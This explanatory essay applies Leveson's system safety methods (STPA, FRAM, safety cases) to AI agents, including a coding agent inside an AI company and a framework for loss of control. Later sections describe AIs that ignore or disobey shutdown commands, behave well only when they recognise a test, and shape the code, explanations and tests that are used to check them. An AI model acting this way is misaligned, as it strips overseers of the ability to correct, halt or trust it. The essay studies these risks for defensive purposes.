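The researchers tested the idea only on a formal model of such a system, written in a language called Alloy. Its analyser checks every sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but none when they were applied. The agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants under the rules. This is a useful result about the logic of the rules, but the test did not involve a language model, and the researchers had not yet built the software to intercept real tool calls. The guarantee also depends on correct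 labels, since the rules would not stop the agent from sharing a private appointment labelled "public".

The hazard analysis was brief. Doshi and colleagues mention that the agent might overwrite critical events or move high-priority meetings, but neither rule prevents this. They do not draw a control structure or go through the four types of unsafe control action, which might have led them to further rules. One stricter policy they suggest would block all email after the agent has listed events. But the agent normally has to list events to find a conflict, so this policy would also block the notifications their second rule requires. New rules need analysis, just as the robot's legs did. The simplest option they mention is to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, so that it has nothing private to leak. This is probably also the best option by the ranking above.

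### Keeping a system safe in operation

A hazard analysis rests on assumptions that can stop being true after the system goes into use. Leveson observes that accidents usually follow a change in the system or its surroundings. For planned changes, companies have management of change procedures, which require someone to review the effects on safety before the change is made. She finds that companies often skip these procedures or follow them carelessly. The reviews also have the same limits as the hazard analysis they rely on.

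Nobody reviews unplanned changes, such as workers gradually adopting a shortcut, so Leveson recommends leading indicators, which are measurements that can show risk rising before an accident. She thinks counting leaks, as Shell did, would not have revealed the growing danger before the major accidents of recent decades. She would derive the indicators from the assumptions recorded during the hazard analysis. For example, Shell assumed that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst. A suitable indicator for that assumption is any change in the catalyst's composition, which should have prompted a new laboratory test.

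For the calendar agent, one could regularly check a sample of the privacy labels and repeat the analysis whenever someone connects a new tool or replaces the model. But people can only monitor assumptions they have noticed. Shell's assumption was at least explicit, because it came from a test.

Reports from users are the other main source of feedback. After the first accident in Tyler, AECL told the hospital that it knew of no other overdoses, although a patient in Ontario had received one the previous summer. In commercial aviation, by contrast, investigators examine every incident and the FAA can order corrections to a whole fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby, who describe this system, cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults significantly improves long-run safety, even if some repairs are imperfect and the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

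### The dispute over safety cases

In many industries, the developer submits a safety case before a system goes into use. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, notes that railway and car standards require one and that medical device makers increasingly need one too.

Leveson objects to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. Her main objection, which she summarises in a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, is confirmation bias. People asked to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and reviewers who read the argument have the same bias. She also thinks regulators lack the expertise to judge a different argument for every system. She would prefer prescriptive rules based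 on what has worked before.

The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, a few years after contractors had prepared the safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that it had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool", as *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave did not reject safety cases altogether, but he wanted the people writing them to concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety.

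Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend a more careful use of safety cases, say it is false that developers only ever produce them at the end, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. Hobbs goes further and says research has shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a practice much closer to Leveson's own. Engineers identify hazards, change the design, and repeat this until they have a set of requirements. They build assurance during this process as well as after it. Someone should then try hard to refute the finished argument. The Nimrod safety case provides little evidence about this kind of safety case, because it covered an aircraft that had already been in service for decades.

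Some of Leveson's other arguments are weaker. She claims that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates, which *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls a "bold statement". Even if the rates are higher, safety cases may not be the cause, since offshore drilling is dangerous work and Britain introduced safety cases there because of a disaster. The shortage of expert regulators is also a problem for STPA, as the FAA found. Prescriptive rules need a history of similar systems, which new technology does not have.

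Her point about bias still seems right, and it applies to any document where developers assess their own work. The practical remedy is to have someone look for reasons the system is unsafe, early enough for their findings to change the design.

### What AI systems lack

Bloomfield and Rushby think that this kind of assurance cannot currently be achieved for AI components. Engineers can explain how the design of a conventional critical system works and why it contains few faults. Machine learning systems get their behaviour from training on examples, and their developers cannot give a comparable account of what happens inside them.

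Testing cannot make up for this. Suppose a system has run for n hours without failing and nobody knows anything else about it. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is n/(n + t). The chance that it lasts another n hours is therefore only 50%, the figure Bloomfield and Rushby use. To justify the aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, engineers would have to test for about a billion hours, or around 115,000 years. Even if they ran 1,000 copies at once, the test would take more than a century.

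Understanding the design reduces the amount of testing needed. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no faults, n hours without failure make another 10n likely. The engineers then need only 10,000 hours of testing to cover the first 100,000 hours of use, and experience in service can justify the next period. AI developers cannot reduce testing this way unless they have good grounds for that initial confidence.

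Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend trusting the AI component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler guards that engineers can verify, much like the Therac-20's interlocks or the rules for the calendar agent. This works when the guard can check a clear limit. But a guard for a self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians, which itself takes machine learning, so they suggest layering several different guards, with the simplest outermost.

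AI developers have begun to publish their own safety arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about the risk that its models act against their developers' intentions, and lists ways in which its assessment could be wrong. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for the evaluation group METR. They tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but METR published it without redactions.

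## What AI safety researchers have done with the method

Leveson's textbook is not about AI. AI appears in none of its fourteen chapter titles, and the epilogue, "Looking Forward", is at most two pages. In her 2020 *Communications of the ACM* column, *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?*, Leveson argues that using software to control potentially unsafe systems requires new approaches to software and system engineering. In her 2024 slides, *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, she links new causes of losses especially to software and autonomy.

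Leveson mentions AI in one sentence of her 2026 article. Plant operators now mostly supervise automation, which takes harder thinking than following a fixed procedure, and they make mistakes when they are confused about the state of the system. Leveson expects AI to "exacerbate all of these problems", but she does not discuss AI systems that might resist or mislead their operators.

AI safety researchers tend to cite Leveson's earlier work. Hendrycks's *Safety Engineering*, part of an AI safety textbook, lists *Engineering a Safer World* as a reference, and a LessWrong essay on AI loss of control recommends the same book. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system in time to prevent serious harm. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) and *Exploring Systems-Thinking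 Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) both study it with Leveson's methods. They rely on *Engineering a Safer World* and the *STPA Handbook* rather than Leveson's 2023 textbook. Price may be one reason, since the two older works are free online and the 2023 textbook costs $75. The handbook also contains the instructions an analyst needs.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) made an early general case for applying Leveson's lessons to AI. Dobbe argued that choices about the model or algorithm alone cannot make an AI system safe, and that the hazard analysis must also cover where people use the system, whom it affects and which institutions surround it. Carlucci and colleagues cite *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which Dobbe wrote with Rismani and Moon, as a recent application of STPA to AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier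 AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to an AI agent that supports research inside an AI company.

### A coding agent inside an AI company

AI companies use their own models to write code and run experiments. Carlucci and colleagues analysed this practice at an imaginary company pieced together from documents by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others. They gave the company realistic safeguards, including automated monitors, human review of code and restrictions on what the model can run. They asked how people could still lose the ability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the model's changes in time.

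The researchers decided not to estimate the risk numerically. Catastrophic loss of control has never happened, so there is no past rate to start from, and there is no established way to break it down into steps.

The researchers listed six losses but concentrated on two, the loss of proprietary information and the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code. The others concern ethical standards and safety policies, reputation, revenue and legal standing. Deaths are not on the list because the researchers took the company's point of view and treated harm to the public as a loss for society, one level above the company. This keeps the analysis manageable, but the choice matters because people outside the company also have a stake in whether it keeps control of its models.

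The team identified eight hazards that could lead to these losses. For example, the agent may have more access than its task requires, act faster than anyone can notice and intervene, or have influenced the tests meant to evaluate it.

The control structure has three controllers: a safety oversight team, the software engineer who uses the agent, and the agent itself. The agent is also a process that the other two control. Together they have seven commands:

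| Controller | Command | Example of how it becomes unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | Shut down the agent | Not given when the agent has stopped responding |
| Software engineer | Send instructions by chat | Given only after the agent has finished the task wrongly |
| Software engineer | Change the agent's permissions | Not given when the agent has more access than it needs |
| Oversight team | Shut down the agent | Given only after the agent has produced harmful output |
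| Oversight team | Replace the output with a trusted model's | Not given when the output is harmful |
| AI agent | Write code | Given after the engineer has cancelled the task |
| AI agent | Run commands on the computer | Given when the commands go beyond the task |

The full table has 22 unsafe control actions, which the researchers describe as only a subset of those a complete analysis would produce. The seven commands do not include the engineer's decision to accept the agent's code into the shared codebase, although one of the eight hazards is that people use the agent's output without checking it independently. The table also has no entry for replacing a harmful output too late, which seems as dangerous as a late shutdown.

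A language model then generated about 250 loss scenarios. Even after checking, these were too specific to be useful, so a second instance of the model sorted them into about 30 general types (the final table lists 35). The researchers warn that using a language model this way can skew which scenarios get attention, and they call the results candidates.

### A shutdown order that comes too late

One hazard in the analysis is that the safeguards do not match the model's actual abilities or autonomy. This could happen if the company upgrades the model and keeps the old safeguards. The first constraint that follows from this hazard is that the safeguards must always match or exceed those abilities. The second is that if the safeguards fall short, the company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen them or limit the model to what they can cover.

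The unsafe control action is that the oversight team shuts the agent down too late, after it has produced harmful output. The team might correctly see that it should stop the agent but have to wait for the company's slow approval procedure. In other scenarios, the warning sits in a queue or gets lost among routine reports. The harmful output may also have spread through automated systems before the shutdown order arrives.

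The approval scenario is typical of what STPA can find, but it is only loosely related to the hazard, since a late order does not cause the safeguards to fall behind the model's abilities. The scenario fits better with the hazard that the agent acts faster than the oversight process can respond, but the researchers' table does not connect it to that hazard.

A delay in shutting down an AI agent could give it time to take many more actions. OpenAI has reported a delay of about 30 minutes before people review a flagged interaction. Suppose that approving a shutdown takes another hour and that the agent keeps taking one action every ten seconds (both figures are invented). It would take 540 more actions before the shutdown order arrived, compared with 360 if review were instant and 180 if approval were instant.

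Most of those actions, such as reading files, would probably be harmless, and human reviewers would keep some bad code out of the shared codebase. Another of the researchers' constraints is to slow the agent down or hold back its output until oversight catches up, which may be a better solution than speeding up the procedure. If the company held every change for two hours, an order given after 90 minutes would come in time to stop the changes from taking effect. However, the agent would lose much of the speed that makes it useful.

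### Who may restrict a model

Carlucci and colleagues also examined who has authority to give such orders. They combined companies' safety frameworks, risk reports and current law into one description of how a company governs its models. Then they applied STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a related method for finding missing controllers, commands and feedback in an early description of a system.

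The published documents cover monitoring and access controls in some detail, but are vaguer about who maintains the policies behind them. For example, software may block any command not on an approved list, but the researchers found nobody assigned to keep that list up to date. Reviewers check changes one at a time, so they could miss a gradual loosening of the rules.

The researchers also report that the documents name someone who may widen deployment but no one with authority to narrow it. The person named is an executive-level safety officer, who can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete. The researchers' own table partly contradicts this finding, because it lists the same officer as able to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The finding does hold more narrowly, for models already in use. Companies describe some ability to pause or restrict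 such a model if their confidence in it drops, but the documents do not identify who gives that order.

The researchers acknowledge that a company may well have appointed someone without publishing the fact. Outsiders cannot check, which matters most where the law imposes a duty. California's SB 53, for example, requires companies to assess catastrophic risk and summarise it every quarter, but the documents also name nobody responsible for doing this.

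### How safeguards weaken in ordinary use

The team's third method comes from Hollnagel, Leveson's opponent in the dispute over Safety-II. His Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) examines how normal variation in everyday work can combine to cause harm, even if every control works as designed. The researchers found four ways this could happen:

- Several safeguards weaken together because they face the same pressures. Managers grant more exceptions and remove alarms that have never caught anything, while reviewers have more and more code to check.
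- A new model arrives, and the monitors are still set up for the old one.
- The agent's code accumulates until its habits become the standard for judging its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation together with its code, and end up confirming the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

The last of these concerns whether to accept the agent's code, the decision that the STPA left out. Hollnagel's method, FRAM, therefore filled a gap in this application of Leveson's. FRAM needed some adjustment because it assumes that technology behaves fairly consistently, which AI agents do not. It is also designed for observing real work, and the researchers had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to happen.

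That lack of inside information limits the whole study. Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of these hazards occurs at a real company. They also decline to rank the hazards, because estimates of severity and likelihood based on public documents would look more precise than they are. They leave the ranking to companies, which have their own incident records. They recommend that regulators ask for regular figures, such as the time from an alert to an intervention and the number of exceptions to the rules, with sensitive details going only to an auditor. Those figures would also help with the ranking.

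The researchers say that tests of the model alone would not have produced their findings, which is true almost by definition because such tests do not examine the organisation. It would be more useful to compare the findings with what a company's own safety staff already know. The fertilizer plant study compared an STPA with a real incident, and an AI company could do the same. OpenAI has reported about 1,000 moderately serious alerts over five months. Analysts who had not seen those records could do an STPA and then check how many of the underlying problems they had predicted.

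### A general framework for loss of control

Barrett and colleagues wanted a tool that would work for many different systems. They produced a table of ways AI can undermine a feedback loop, for analysts to use as prompts during steps 3 and 4 of STPA. To fill the table, the researchers took each part of the loop and asked how an AI inside the controlled process could cause problems there.

Some of the problems come from people's decisions or beliefs. People may see that they should switch a system off but refuse because their business depends on it, or relax a rule because nothing has gone wrong yet. They may also misjudge the AI's abilities, or think it has the goals they intended because their tests could not reveal the difference. The AI may ignore a command that conflicts with its goals, or disobey because it understands the situation better than its controller and obeying would be dangerous.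 Commands and feedback can also arrive late or not at all.

Each row connects one of these problems to properties of the AI, such as its awareness of its own situation. Someone responsible for a particular system can start with a hazard and look up possible causes, while a regulator can start with a property of AI and see what it might lead to.

The researchers tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They found the table straightforward to use, and many of its rows applied. This is a weak test, because they applied their own table to an invented case and did not compare their results with those of analysts working without it. They do not claim that their framework is the best.

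The framework covers only the simplest arrangement, in which people control an operating process that contains an AI. It does not yet fully address systems that have several AI agents, modify themselves or their own training, have no single controller, or have controllers that are part human and part AI. Companies already use some of these arrangements. The documents that Carlucci and colleagues collected describe AI models monitoring other AI models, and at least one company running parallel agents that share their findings and code.

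These cases are hard for STPA because it starts with a diagram of who controls what. If an AI can change its own training or tools, the diagram can become wrong while the system is running. If there is no single controller, analysts may not know whose responsibilities to write down or who should enforce the resulting constraints.

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the framework could be applied to AI that far exceeds human abilities. They suggest that if nobody could control such a system, trying to model its control structure might at least show its designers that they should not build it. But a diagram of the control structure could also give false comfort, because designers could easily draw an arrow for a shutdown command that the real system would not obey.

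### When an AI may mislead its controllers

STPA allows for deception. Leveson says it identifies scenarios with both intentional and unintentional causes and does not distinguish between them. Carlucci and colleagues include misleading feedback among their types of loss scenario, and Barrett and colleagues include an AI that behaves well in tests because it recognises that they are tests. People also mislead their controllers, as staff did when they reported fewer incidents because agencies rewarded low numbers. But Barrett and colleagues caution that the speed and scale of AI deception may make it different in kind from human deception.

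Listing false feedback as a possible cause does not show whether the feedback is false. Engineers can check an ordinary sensor against a second, independent measurement, as with the airliner's wheel speed. A faulty wheel sensor does not corrupt the other instrument, but a deceptive AI might influence both sources. For example, a coding agent can write the code, the explanation of the code and some of the tests, so agreement among the three is weak evidence that the code is safe.

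A check's value depends on how often it catches deception, which an STPA diagram does not show. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that an agent is trying to mislead its overseers, and that an honest agent always passes the check. If the check catches 80% of deceptive agents, a pass lowers the chance to about 2%. If it catches only 5%, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9.5%.

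Only experiments can measure that catch rate. Companies already run control evaluations, in which they give an agent a harmful goal, such as sabotaging code, and test how the monitors respond. These evaluations provide some evidence, but an agent told to misbehave may act differently from one that has its own reasons to misbehave.

STPA can still show where people depend on information that the AI produces or could influence. FRAM is less suited to this, because it assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. Two constraints from the coding agent study address the problem. People must have access to monitoring data that automated components have not filtered, and they must maintain the safety tests independently of the system under test. The first constraint is hard to meet because, in the arrangements the study describes, people review only tens of cases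 a week, and AI models choose which ones.
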